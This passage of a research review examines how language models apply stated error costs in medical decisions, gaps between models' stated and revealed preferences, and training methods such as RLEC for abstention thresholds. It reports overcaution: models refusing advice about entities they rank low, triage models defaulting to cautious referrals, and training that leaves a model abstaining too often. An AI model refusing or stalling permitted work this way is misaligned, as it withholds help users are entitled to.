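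The wording of the question also weakens the conclusion that models can't describe the costs they use. The prompts asked what the relative costs "should be", not which costs the model applies. A doctor could sincerely say that a missed case should count ten times as much as a false alarm and admit to practising differently. The results show that a model's view of the right costs is a poor guide to its decisions. A test of self-description could ask the model to predict its own decisions about a set of patients, or to give the costs that would best reproduce those decisions.

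### Stating the costs in the prompt

Yamin, Tang and colleagues next told the models the costs of a false alarm, a missed case and a deferral, collected new decisions and fitted the costs again. They measured how far each cost ratio had moved from its starting point towards the target, on a logarithmic scale. If a model starts with a ratio of 2 and the prompt implies 8, a new ratio of 4 is halfway there, a ratio of 16 overshoots, and a ratio of 1 is a move in the wrong direction. They counted anything between 80% and 120% of the way as approximately on target, which here is a ratio between about 6.1 and 10.6.

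The ratios usually moved in the right direction. GPT-5's ratio moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1's did so more often than any other model's. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to land near the target, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning was the most likely to fall short, and Llama was the most likely to overshoot.

If a model ignored the stated costs, its ratios would move the wrong way by chance about half the time. GPT-5's ratios did so much less often, so the stated costs did affect its decisions. Some of the wrong moves may be trivial. If a model starts at 7 and the target is 8, a drift to 6 counts as a large wrong move relative to the distance to the target, but it changes the threshold for a yes-or-no choice by less than two percentage points. Small drifts like this could help explain why wrong moves were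 more common for the weight on missed cases than for deferral. Some models started with a deferral cost near zero, where almost any change is an increase.

The prompt may have caused some of the failures. It includes an instruction to "consider" the loss function but none to minimise the expected loss, so it supplies payoffs without a decision rule. It also defines "Yes" as meaning that the patient is likely to have the condition. If a patient has a 20% chance of being ill and a missed case carries ten times the loss of a false alarm, "Yes" minimises the expected loss but falsely states that the patient is likely to be ill. A model that puts truthfulness first would answer "No".

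The cost of deferring is ambiguous too. The prompt defines the total loss as the misclassification loss plus the deferral cost, and a model that defers is still asked for a diagnosis. Under one reasonable reading, deferring incurs both the deferral cost and the loss from any error in that diagnosis, so it never helps. The fitted costs are based on the assumption that a model that defers incurs only the deferral cost.

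After reading the costs stated in the prompt, all four models made decisions that matched their newly fitted costs 74% to 77% of the time. This match rate measures how well some set of costs describes the decisions, not whether the model adopted the stated costs.

### Can the fitted costs predict whether stating costs will help?

A user who knows a model's default costs might be able to predict how much its decisions would improve if the prompt stated different ones. To test this, the study simulated a chooser with the model's reported beliefs, first using the model's default costs and then the costs stated in the prompt. The predicted improvement was the percentage fall in total loss between the two simulations, calculated from patients' true diagnoses and the stated costs. The study compared this prediction with the actual fall in the model's loss when the prompt included those costs.

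The correlation was 0.56, so the predictions explain about 31% of the variation in the actual benefit. They are useful for judging roughly where stating the costs will help most, but not for forecasting the gain in a particular case. The correlation also doesn't show whether the predicted gains are the right size, since it would be perfect even if every prediction were twice the actual gain.

When the simulation used the costs fitted after the model had read the prompt, the correlation rose to 0.91. Yamin, Tang and colleagues conclude that the weaker correlation mainly reflects models' imperfect adoption of the stated costs, rather than behaviour that no set of costs can describe. This is plausible, but the fitted costs were estimated from the same decisions whose benefit the simulation is supposed to predict, so the high correlation mostly shows that three numbers summarise those decisions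 well.

Both figures also come from observations that are not independent. The reported p-values are consistent with 96 data points, which would be six cost functions for each of the 16 pairs of model and condition. The six points for each pair share the same patients, beliefs and default decisions, so the evidence is weaker than it would be with 96 independent points.

### Why does supplying a probability change the fitted costs?

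The study also tested whether the models made better decisions when the prompt gave a probability but no costs. In one version, the probability was the model's own earlier estimate. In another, it was a reference probability calculated from patient data or from statistical models specified by clinicians. If beliefs and costs were fully separate, a better probability would change the belief but not the cost ratios.

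Instead, the models deferred less and their fitted costs of deferring rose, even when the prompt supplied only the model's own estimate. Their decisions also became much more consistent. With its own estimate in the prompt, GPT-5 with high reasoning made the decision its fitted costs implied for every patient, up from 74.6% of patients without the estimate.

Predictions that treated the supplied probability only as a change in belief had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual benefit, so larger predicted gains tended to go with slightly smaller real ones. The correlation was 0.75 when the simulation also used the costs fitted after the change, but this result is circular in the same way as the 0.91.

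Yamin, Tang and colleagues say the models act as if deferring becomes more costly once they are given a probability. The wording of the prompt suggests a simpler cause. The model must answer whether it can decide if the patient is likely to have the condition, which may be hard from a description alone. If the prompt gives an estimated probability of 70%, the model can answer "Yes" just because 70% is more than half. A model that did this for every patient would never defer and would look perfectly consistent, but it wouldn't have weighed any costs.

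There is also a good reason to defer less when the probability is given. A doctor who thinks the chance of disease is about 60% but could easily be wrong may want another test, and may see less point in one after being given a reliable figure of 60%. The fitted loss function does not include confidence in the probability, so a change in deferral caused by greater confidence appears as a change in the cost of deferring. Offering "order further tests" as an explicit action, in prompts with and without the probability, would help separate the effect of confidence from that of the wording.

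### Seven cost ratios in emergency triage

A later experiment used clearer instructions and got more encouraging results. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) asked models whether patients should go to the emergency department immediately. They tested six models at three levels of reasoning each (18 configurations) on 1,248 versions of cases written by clinicians. In the prompt, they set the cost of a missed emergency at between 0.01 and 100 times the cost of a needless visit. They instructed the model to minimise expected cost and defined "YES" as going to the emergency department, not as a claim about what is likely.

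As in the diagnosis study, the model gave its probability in a separate conversation, and the researchers fitted the cost ratio that best explained its decisions.

| Configuration | How the fitted ratio responded to the stated one |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, at every level of reasoning | Followed it closely over most of the range |
| GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek V4, with reasoning | Followed it closely over most of the range |
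| GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek V4, with little or no reasoning | Barely moved, and kept a heavy weight on missed emergencies |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 | Moved in the right direction, but too little, especially at the extremes |

The prompt allowed only the decision as a reply, so a model with reasoning turned off could not write out an estimate or a calculation. GPT-5.4 succeeded with minimal reasoning, so not every model needs to write out its working.

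Trouble calculating the threshold from the costs doesn't seem to explain why the weaker configurations failed. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues also ran a version that stated the threshold directly, such as 0.09 for a cost ratio of ten, and the results were similar. Configurations without reasoning generally kept referring patients at fairly low probabilities, even when the prompt set a much higher threshold. The difficulty must therefore lie in estimating the probability, comparing it with the threshold, or acting on that comparison rather than defaulting to caution.

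GPT-5-mini did not show the same success on factual questions, where raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 hardly changed how often it declined to answer. Applying costs to a patient's condition may be easier for a model than applying them to the chance that its own answer is wrong. However, the prompts and possibly the reasoning settings also differed, so this comparison can't isolate the cause.

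The practical effect of Claude's weaker response depends on the stated ratio. A stated ratio of 100 implies a threshold of about 1%. If the fitted ratio were only 20, the threshold would be 4.8%, and the model would make the wrong choice only for patients whose probabilities fall between the two thresholds. A stated ratio of 0.1 implies a threshold of 90.9%. If the fitted ratio were 0.5, which is also off by a factor of five, the threshold would drop to 66.7%, and this could affect many more patients.

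The 1,248 cases probably cover only about 78 different medical situations, because the original study created 16 versions of each case by changing details such as the patient's race and sex. The statistical intervals may be too narrow because they come from resampling individual versions. But this can't explain the large contrast between models that follow the ratio across a thousandfold range and models that barely respond to it.

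Yamin, Kelly and colleagues recommend stating priorities in ordinary language, and they describe their own instructions that way. But their printed prompt lists numerical costs, mentions training in decision analysis and includes an instruction to minimize expected cost. The experiment is good evidence of how models respond to prompts of that kind, but it provides little evidence about whether a model would respond as well to "be especially careful not to miss an emergency".

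When prompts left out the costs, the models' default ratios ranged from a moderate to a strong weight on missed emergencies, and they changed with the level of reasoning. An earlier study by other researchers found very different behavior in ChatGPT Health, a consumer service reportedly built on GPT-5-mini. It identified only 48% of clear emergencies and sent about 10% of other patients to the emergency department. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues found that telling GPT-5-mini to weight missed emergencies five or ten times as heavily increased the share it caught by roughly 50%, without increasing needless referrals.

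The researchers attribute much of the product's poor performance to an unstated preference against referral, but a different referral threshold can't be the whole explanation. Lowering the threshold normally adds needless referrals as well as catching more emergencies. An improvement without more needless referrals therefore suggests that the original decisions were also inconsistent with the model's own ranking of patients. They acknowledge that the product caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would allow at the same rate of false alarms. They had no access to the product's system prompt or to the version used in the earlier study, so they couldn't test whether stating the costs would have fixed the product's decisions.

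## How far does the gap between stated and revealed preferences depend on how they are measured?

When Yamin and colleagues asked models what penalty a missed diagnosis should carry and then estimated the penalty from the models' decisions, the two often disagreed. Other researchers have reported similar gaps for moral principles, charities and human lives. The size of the measured gap depends heavily on the method. Changing only which answers are permitted can turn strong agreement between stated and revealed preferences into no agreement.

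### Two terms from economics

Economists call what people say they want "stated preferences" and what their choices imply "revealed preferences". A shopper may say that animal welfare matters to him and still buy the cheapest eggs. The terms fit language models imperfectly. The shopper's choice is informative partly because he pays for the eggs, whereas most "revealed" preferences of models are answers about imaginary situations. Economists would usually class a person's answers to such questions as stated preferences. Studies of models also use the terms differently. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses "stated" for the choices between pairs of outcomes that it collects from models, while other studies count a choice between two actions in a written dilemma as revealed.

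Models are much easier than people to test repeatedly, because a model can answer the same question many times, each in a new conversation, without remembering its earlier answers. A tester can therefore estimate how often it makes each choice, swap the order of the options, and tell a firm preference from random answering.

Researchers use "gap" to describe at least three comparisons. Some compare a general principle that a model endorses with its choices in particular scenarios. Others rank outcomes from a model's pairwise choices and check whether it does better work when a highly ranked outcome is at stake. Yamin and colleagues compare the objective a model describes with its decisions. A model could be consistent on one comparison and inconsistent on another. Comparing a model's reported confidence with its choice to answer is a different kind of comparison, because confidence is a belief,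 not a preference.

### A principle and a scenario

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) wrote 23 general questions, each with two competing principles as answers, and paired every question with several concrete scenarios. They asked the model each general question in ten paraphrases. They used a new conversation for every prompt, because a model that sees the principle and the scenario together tends to keep its answers consistent.

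Let p be the share of paraphrases in which the model picks its favoured principle, and q the share of scenarios in which its choice fits that principle. The deviation is |q − p|. Gu and colleagues also calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

$$D_{KL}=q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

A model that endorses a principle in 90% of the paraphrases and follows it in 50% of the scenarios has a deviation of 0.4 and a divergence of 0.51.

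GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash had almost the same average deviation (0.37 and 0.36), but GPT-4.1 had a higher average divergence (0.70, against 0.42 for Gemini). Gu and colleagues infer that context changes GPT-4.1's internal reasoning more deeply than Gemini's. But both scores come from the same two frequencies, and for a given deviation, the divergence is larger when the answers to the general question are close to unanimous. A fall from 60% to 20%, for example, is a deviation of 0.4 but a divergence of only 0.33.

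Chance also inflates the deviation when there are so few prompts. A model that answered ten general questions and ten scenarios at random would have an average deviation of about 0.18.

Some of the deviations may not be inconsistencies. GPT-4.1 answered that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In a scenario where a car was about to hit five pedestrians, it chose to swerve if that meant hitting one other person, but not if it meant hitting two. Gu and colleagues count the second choice as a deviation, although the general question was only about sacrificing one person.

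GPT-4.1's reversal in a dating scenario is harder to justify. As "Peter", it chose a very attractive partner who earned $70,000 over an average-looking one who earned $90,000. As "Kate", with the same looks and income as Peter, it chose the richer partner. Its explanation mentioned compatibility and financial security but not sex, the only thing that had changed. This is good evidence that a small change of context can reverse a choice, but weaker evidence of a gap between principle and practice, because the general question was whether people put looks above money, not what the model itself prefers.

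Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose in the scenarios but gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions, despite the instruction to choose. Gu and colleagues therefore excluded it from the comparison.

### Room for "it depends"

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested how neutral answers affect the measured gap. They asked 24 models which of two values, such as truthfulness and privacy, should take priority, for every pair from a list of 16. The models then chose between two actions in each of 3,000 dilemmas about AI systems. Labels from an earlier project specify which values each action supports, so every choice counts as a win for some values and a loss for others.

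This gives two rankings of the 16 values for each model. Mahajan and colleagues compared them with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. In some versions, the model could also answer that both options deserve equal weight or that it depends.

| Neutral answers allowed when comparing values | Neutral answers allowed in the dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
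|---|---|---|
| No | No | Varies widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Yes | No | Much higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Yes | Yes | Near zero or negative for many models |

When allowed to, the models gave neutral answers to between 48% and 100% of the value comparisons. Mahajan and colleagues dropped these answers before ranking the values, which should raise the correlation between stated and revealed preferences. For example, a model may firmly rank truthfulness above creativity but have no consistent preference between privacy and respect. If forced to choose between privacy and respect, it gives an arbitrary answer, which affects its stated ranking but is unlikely to match its choices in the dilemmas. Some of the rise in correlation may also come from wording, since the forced version follows the earlier project's prompts and the version with neutral options uses five new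 templates.

Llama's choices in the dilemmas were the same in the first two rows of the table. Only the measurement of its stated values changed, so the model behaved no more consistently at 0.7 than at 0.2.

The collapse in the last row is also partly due to the method. If a model answers "it depends" in 95% of the dilemmas, only 150 choices remain for ranking 16 values, and those dilemmas may be unusual. We would then expect a correlation near zero even from a model whose few firm choices fit its stated values quite well. Mahajan and colleagues therefore call the correlation unreliable in this condition.

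They also tried to close the gap by putting each model's own stated ranking in the system prompt. The prompt told the model to find the highest-ranked value on each side of a dilemma and choose the side whose value ranked higher. This instructed rule should help if models fail to act on their values only because nobody told them to. A few small models, such as Ministral 3B and Gemma 3 4B, improved modestly, but many others got worse, including all the Claude models.

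However, the correlation is a poor test of whether a model obeyed this rule. Suppose truthfulness ranks first and creativity last, but the two usually support the same action. A model that follows the rule perfectly will usually choose that action, so creativity will have a high win rate despite ranking last. The strict ranking also orders values that the model had declined to choose between. Checking each choice against the rule would show directly whether the models followed it.

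### Fitting a utility to pairwise choices

Mazeika and colleagues drew much stronger conclusions from forced choices. They showed 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as a reply. They asked each question in both orders and pooled the replies, so a model that always answers "A" counts as indifferent.

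They then gave each outcome x a utility with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and looked for the values that best fit the choices. The probability of choosing x over y is

$$P(x\succ y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 apart and both standard deviations are 1, the model should choose the better outcome 76% of the time. The choices of larger models fit this formula better, and fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

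The best-known result concerns the value of human lives. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utility of saving N people from a country as a ln N + b, and looked for the numbers at which two countries have equal utility. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life. If a is the same for both countries, this exchange rate is

$$\frac{N_1}{N_2}=e^{(b_2-b_1)/a}$$

so it is very sensitive to a. A difference of 0.5 between the countries gives a rate of 1.6 when a is 1, but 12 when a is 0.2. A slight leaning towards one country can therefore look extreme if the model responds only weakly to the number of lives.

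Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the forced choice had produced the ranking of countries. They had GPT-4o compare the same countries on a four-point scale with no midpoint, and it favoured some over others. On a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" for every pair. The ranking therefore appeared only when GPT-4o had to choose. But developers may have trained GPT-4o to give the acceptable answer whenever one is available, in which case a leaning could still affect decisions that have no neutral option.

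Forced answers can also hide more than one ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, gave seven open models repeated forced choices. Suppose a model has a single ranking and the same random noise affects every item. If it chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, it must choose A over C at least 70% of the time. Nearly every combination of model and task broke this condition by more than chance would explain.

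The formula in *Utility Engineering* can pass that test because it lets the noise differ between outcomes. But it can't produce a cycle in a model's majority choices, and Chawla and colleagues found such cycles. In one set of moral dilemmas, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

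Chawla and colleagues could often predict choices better by assuming that a model switches between several rankings and sometimes picks at random. Describing DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices in the moral dilemmas took the equivalent of about 4.9 rankings, while Gemma 4 31B's took only one. The researchers suggest that a model contains several coherent sets of values, but extra rankings can also come from unreliable knowledge. When OLMo 3 7B compared the populations of American cities in a control task, describing its choices also took about 4.9 rankings, although cities have only one true order of size.

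### A preferred outcome as a prize

Even a perfectly coherent ranking might have no effect outside the questions that produced it. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, and the largest models named their highest-ranked option just over 60% of the time. Those answers are still stated preferences. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) instead tests whether models write better when an outcome they prefer depends on how well they write.

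They first fitted utilities for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, in four domains: people of different religions, people of different countries, animals, and political policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out pairwise choices on average and at least 88.9% in every case. Easy pairs probably raised this accuracy, since many outcomes differ in the number of lives saved.

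Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. It was told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its piece was judged the best. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three other models judged the two pieces without seeing the outcomes attached to them. The same method was used for several other contrasts.

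| Difference between the two prompts | Piece counted as the winner | Win rate, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Prize the model ranks high or low | High-ranked prize | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort or none | Appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | "World-class" | 61.2% |
| Harmful prize or no prize | Harmful prize | 40.5% |

The preferred prize had no clear effect in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the appeal for effort had a clear effect in 25 of them. The interval for the preferred prize's win rate runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, and the judges found no winner in over half of the pairs. So even at the top of that interval, the preferred prize would win only about three more comparisons per hundred than the other prize.

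Zhou and Ackerman checked the most obvious alternative explanations. Larger differences in fitted utility didn't lead to larger differences in essay quality, and letting the models reason before writing made no difference. The models also had room to improve, since the appeal for effort easily beat the ordinary prompt, but offering preferred prizes didn't beat it.

The comparison with the appeal for effort isn't quite fair, however, because the appeal is an instruction to write better, while the prize is only a possible reason to. The prompt also included an instruction to focus only on the topic. A model trained to do its best on every task should write equally well for either prize, and most users would want it to. The result for harmful prizes shows that models don't simply ignore the prize, but a learned reluctance to help with harm could explain that result without any fitted utility.

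An earlier experiment found that models' preferences had some effects on their behaviour in other contexts, so Zhou and Ackerman's conclusion that coherent choices aren't evidence of such effects is too broad. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) had five frontier models rank 72 entities that a user might donate to, then tested the models in separate conversations. The rankings had correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 with the models' donation advice, which is hardly surprising because "which do you prefer?" and "which should I support?" are similar questions. The models' refusals are stronger evidence that preferences affect behaviour. All five models refused more often to give advice about entities they ranked low (correlations of 0.57 to 0.83), although controversy could both lower an entity's rank and make refusals more likely.

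The same preference rankings of entities had little relation to how well the models performed. When correct answers to reading questions would earn money for an entity, two models scored less than one percentage point higher for entities they preferred, one scored lower and two showed no difference. Slama and colleagues found no effect on longer tasks with tools, but their sample was too small to detect a modest one.

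As a measure of preference, choosing a task is closer to giving advice than to doing the work well. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), models' reported motivation for a task predicted whether they would choose it over another in a separate session, where they had to carry out the task they chose. When a model chose different tasks on two attempts, its motivation scores for them didn't differ significantly, as expected if it were indifferent between them.

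### Telling the explanations apart

A measured gap could mean that the model's preferences are unstable, that it is indifferent and the question forced an answer, or that it has a stable preference but nobody asked it to act on that preference. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) gives some support to the third explanation. Three open models took 15 tests of social and environmental preferences, ten established and five new, and then played three games about shared resources and costs. When the models had no instructions about priorities, their test answers implied that they valued a partner's payoff about as much as their own, but they gave it almost no weight in the games. Preferences fitted to one game helped to predict choices in the others, so random instability is a poor explanation for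 the difference.

When Abels and colleagues described the priorities in the prompt, the fitted preferences followed them fairly well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 in the games. These correlations are high partly because of extreme profiles. Models told to care only about the environment should have given it a weight of 1, but their fitted weight was 0.99 in one game and 0.42 in another. How much of the gap an instruction closes can therefore depend on the setting.

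A better experiment would put the same pair of options through several tests, because the three explanations predict different results:

| Test | Indifferent | Unstable | Stable but not asked to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice, repeated in new conversations and both orders | About even after averaging the orders | Depends on the wording or the run | Nearly always the same |
| Neutral answer allowed | Usually neutral | Neutral in some versions | Rarely neutral |
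| Small bonus added to one option | Picks the improved option | Still depends on the wording or the run | Usually keeps its choice |
| Instruction to act on its own ranking | No clear ranking to act on | Works in some versions | Choices now follow the ranking |

The writing competition did not include a test in which the model is told to write better for outcomes it prefers. If quality then followed the model's ranking of outcomes, the earlier result would reflect the lack of such an instruction. If quality did not follow the ranking, but a plain appeal for effort still raised it, the model would be failing to use its ranking even when told to.

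Unequal numbers could also clarify GPT-4o's answers about countries. A tester could offer a choice between saving ten Japanese lives and a hundred American ones, with "No preference" allowed. A model that values all lives equally should save the hundred Americans, while one that values a Japanese life as much as ten American lives should be close to indifferent. If the choice were between ten Japanese and twenty American lives, the first model should save the Americans and the second the Japanese. A model that answered "No preference" in both cases would be declining to compare the lives rather than valuing them equally.

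## Can training or an outside rule make choices follow the stated threshold?

Stating a threshold or a list of penalties in the prompt often changes a model's choices too little, or by an amount that depends on the wording. Developers can also train the model on examples of correct choices, reward it for choices that score well under the stated rule, or have a program make the choice by comparing the model's confidence with the threshold.

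### Training on the model's own beliefs

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues used training examples to improve the six small models in their benchmark of decisions with unequal error costs. Each example pairs the probability the model reported before seeing any costs with the action that minimises expected cost at that probability. If a model puts a student's chance of dropping out at 15% and the threshold is 9.1%, the example pairs 15% with offering support, whether or not the student dropped out. The training therefore needs no outcome data, and it teaches the model to apply the costs without trying to improve its forecasts.

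One version of the training examples gives only the probability and the decision. The other also includes reasoning about the evidence and a worked calculation with the payoffs. To test whether the models could apply what they learned to new cases, the researchers kept five of the 20 domains out of training and left out two of the eight framings in each training run. The framings form four pairs with similar payoffs, such as insurance and intervention, so a run could leave out both framings in one pair or one framing from each of two pairs.

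After training on the short examples, every model contradicted its own reported probability less often in every kind of test. For five models, the error rate in new domains was within 3 percentage points of the rate in familiar ones, and for the sixth it was lower. New framings were harder, and when training left out a whole pair, 16% to 43% of decisions still contradicted the reported probability.

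The worked calculations helped more on familiar framings, where the three more capable models got fewer than 2% of their decisions wrong, compared with 5% to 8% when they were prompted to reason step by step without training. But when a whole pair was missing from training, three of the six models did worse than they had with that prompt before training.

New payoff structures may be hard because similar figures can call for opposite choices. Someone offered insurance for 100 should buy it if the loss is likely enough. Someone offered a fee of either 100 for certain or 600 only if a case succeeds should take the 100 if success is *unlikely* enough. A model trained only on offers like the insurance could learn to choose the certain amount when the event is likely, and then choose the wrong fee. Error rates for each missing pair would help test this, but the study pools them.

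The models' beliefs showed the opposite pattern. Training with short examples cut the excess shift in beliefs from 0.16–0.24 to 0.02–0.12. New framings raised it by at most 0.02, while new domains doubled or tripled it. So a developer who changes only the domain should check that the model's beliefs stay stable, and one who changes the type of payoff should check that the model still applies the costs correctly.

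### Checking for a missing cost first

The same study trained models to notice when a prompt leaves out a cost. After training with short examples, five of the six models identified what was missing, or that nothing was, in at least 93% of cases, and the sixth did so in 85%. But these models still misapplied the costs in 12% to 27% of the cases where none was missing, so learning to spot missing costs didn't make them apply the given costs reliably.

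Yamin and colleagues therefore split the task between two trained models. The first checks the prompt and stops if a cost is missing. Otherwise, it passes the case to the second, which was trained only on complete cases with worked calculations. For five of the six models tested, this routed system got both the check and any required decision right 88% to 99% of the time. For the smallest Gemma model, its accuracy was within two points of a single model trained to do both.

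The checking task may be easier than it looks. Only the incomplete prompts have an irrelevant sentence in place of a cost, so a model could learn to detect that sentence instead of checking whether a cost is missing. Adding irrelevant sentences to complete prompts would test this.

### How the size of the penalty disappears

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used this method to teach a small Qwen model to follow a stated threshold. For each mathematics problem, they drew a threshold t at random between 0 and 1 and stated it in the prompt. The rewards followed the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong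 answer. They called this approach Explicit Risk Thresholding.

The trained model abstained about equally often at every threshold. It declined too many problems even at a threshold of zero, where a wrong guess carries no penalty. Its developers attributed this to noise from changing the threshold with every problem.

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced the failure to a more specific cause, the training algorithm's use of rewards. The algorithm, called GRPO, compares each reward R in a group of replies with the group's mean and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation:

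$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

The result is the reply's advantage. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a group contains only two different rewards, and a share ρ of the replies earns the higher one. If the gap between the rewards is g, the higher reward is (1 − ρ)g above the mean, the lower one is ρg below it, and the standard deviation is g√(ρ(1 − ρ)). The gap cancels, which leaves

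$$A_{\text{high}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}},\qquad A_{\text{low}}=-\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}}$$

The size of the penalty no longer matters. Suppose a group of eight replies has seven abstentions and one answer with a 75% chance of being right. The model should answer if the threshold is 50% and the penalty is 1, but abstain if the threshold is 90% and the penalty is 9.

| Calculation | Threshold | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer | Average advantage of answering |
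|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by the standard deviation | 50% | 2.65 | −2.65 | 1.32 |
| Divided by the standard deviation | 90% | 2.65 | −2.65 | 1.32 |
| Difference from the mean only | 50% | 0.875 | −0.875 | 0.44 |
| Difference from the mean only | 90% | 0.875 | −7.875 | −1.31 |

With the division, training encourages the model to answer at both thresholds. In groups like this one, answering has a positive average advantage whenever the answer is more than 50% likely to be right, so the effective threshold is 50% whatever the stated one is. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derived this result two months earlier for models that rarely answer.

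A group with right answers, wrong answers and abstentions keeps some information about the penalty. But He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training. Doubling the group size to 16 produced more of them on mathematics problems, but the model still abstained about equally often at different thresholds.

### Putting the penalty back

The remedy from He's team, which ByteDance led, is called RLEC. It drops the division and uses only the difference from the mean. This creates a new problem, because the penalty is 9 at a threshold of 90% and 99 at 99%, so a few questions with high thresholds can dominate training. RLEC therefore multiplies all the rewards at a threshold t by (1 − t)^b:

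$$R=\begin{cases}(1-t)^b & \text{right answer}\\ -t(1-t)^{b-1} & \text{wrong answer}\\ 0 & \text{abstention}\end{cases}$$

If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected reward is

$$p(1-t)^b-(1-p)\,t(1-t)^{b-1}=(1-t)^{b-1}(p-t)$$

The factor in front is positive for every t below 1, so answering is better than abstaining exactly when p exceeds t, whatever the value of b. But b does change the size of the rewards. At a threshold of 90%, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses 9 when b is 0. When b is 1, a right answer earns 0.1 and a wrong one loses 0.9.

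RLEC raises b steadily from 0 to 1 during training, so the differences between thresholds are large early on and the updates are gentler later. With b fixed at 0, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learned to distinguish thresholds early, but its abstention rate swung sharply. With b fixed at 1, it hardly distinguished them. Restoring the division by the standard deviation also made the differences disappear.

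The evidence for the schedule is weaker. Fixing b at 0.5 gave slightly better scores on the final tests than the schedule did, although the model took longer to distinguish the thresholds. He and colleagues prefer the schedule mainly because it preserved more of the model's ability to answer correctly, especially on competition mathematics. They trained each version only once, so small differences could be due to chance.

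### Did accuracy meet the targets?

RLEC's prompt tells the model to give a final answer only if its confidence is at least t. As t rose from 10% to 90%, the 4B model's average abstention rate over eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%. The model clearly responded to the threshold, but its accuracy at the highest setting was still about nine points below the 90% target. Models trained with Explicit Risk Thresholding or with a fixed penalty barely changed as t rose.

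The study measures such shortfalls by averaging how far accuracy falls below the target over ten targets from 0 to 90%. The gap counts as zero when the model meets the target.

| Benchmark | 4B model's accuracy at a target of 0 | Average shortfall, 4B model | Average shortfall, 30B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 92.2% | 0 points | 0 points |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 70.5% | 0 | 0.3 |
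| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 36.2% | 15.7 | 7.2 |
| AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge) | 14.2% | 25.9 | 20.9 |
| SimpleQA Verified (obscure facts) | 4.8% | 38.1 | 36.8 |
| All eight benchmarks, questions pooled | 57.4% | 1.3 | 0.1 |

The pooled shortfalls look excellent because the easier benchmarks offset the harder ones. On SimpleQA Verified, the 4B model's shortfall is about as large as it would be if only 8% of its answers were right at every target. Its average score across the targets on SimpleQA Verified, AA-Omniscience and GPQA would have been higher if it had declined every question.

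Meeting a target for average accuracy is also easier than following the threshold on each question. Suppose a model gives 90 answers with 99% confidence and ten with 30% confidence. If its confidence is accurate, about 92% of its answers will be right, which meets a 90% target even though ten answers were below the 90% confidence threshold. On GSM8K, the 4B model meets every accuracy target even if it never abstains.

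Better evidence comes from two sets of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. He and colleagues varied the target in steps of one percentage point and sampled 1,024 replies per problem at each target. Abstention rose fairly smoothly, even between 90% and 95%, above any target used in training. Wrong answers also fell much faster than right ones. The model has therefore done more than memorise a few settings, at least for this kind of question.

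The study compares RLEC with RLCR, an earlier method that trains a model to report its confidence and leaves a program to apply the threshold. At 4B, RLCR has the larger pooled shortfall from its accuracy targets, at 9.0 points, probably because it was too cautious rather than overconfident. It has the same shortfall on GSM8K, where it gets 93% of questions right. The study counts accuracy as zero when a model answers nothing, so the 4B model probably declined every question at the 90% target. On a score that rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones, RLCR did better at 4B (0.235 to 0.214) and RLEC did better at 30B (0.261 to 0.236).

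### One model for each penalty

A developer who needs only a few thresholds can train a separate model for each, so that no model has to read the threshold from the prompt. Mohamadi and colleagues did this with a 4B Qwen3.5 model on difficult math problems. The table shows the results on problems not used in training.

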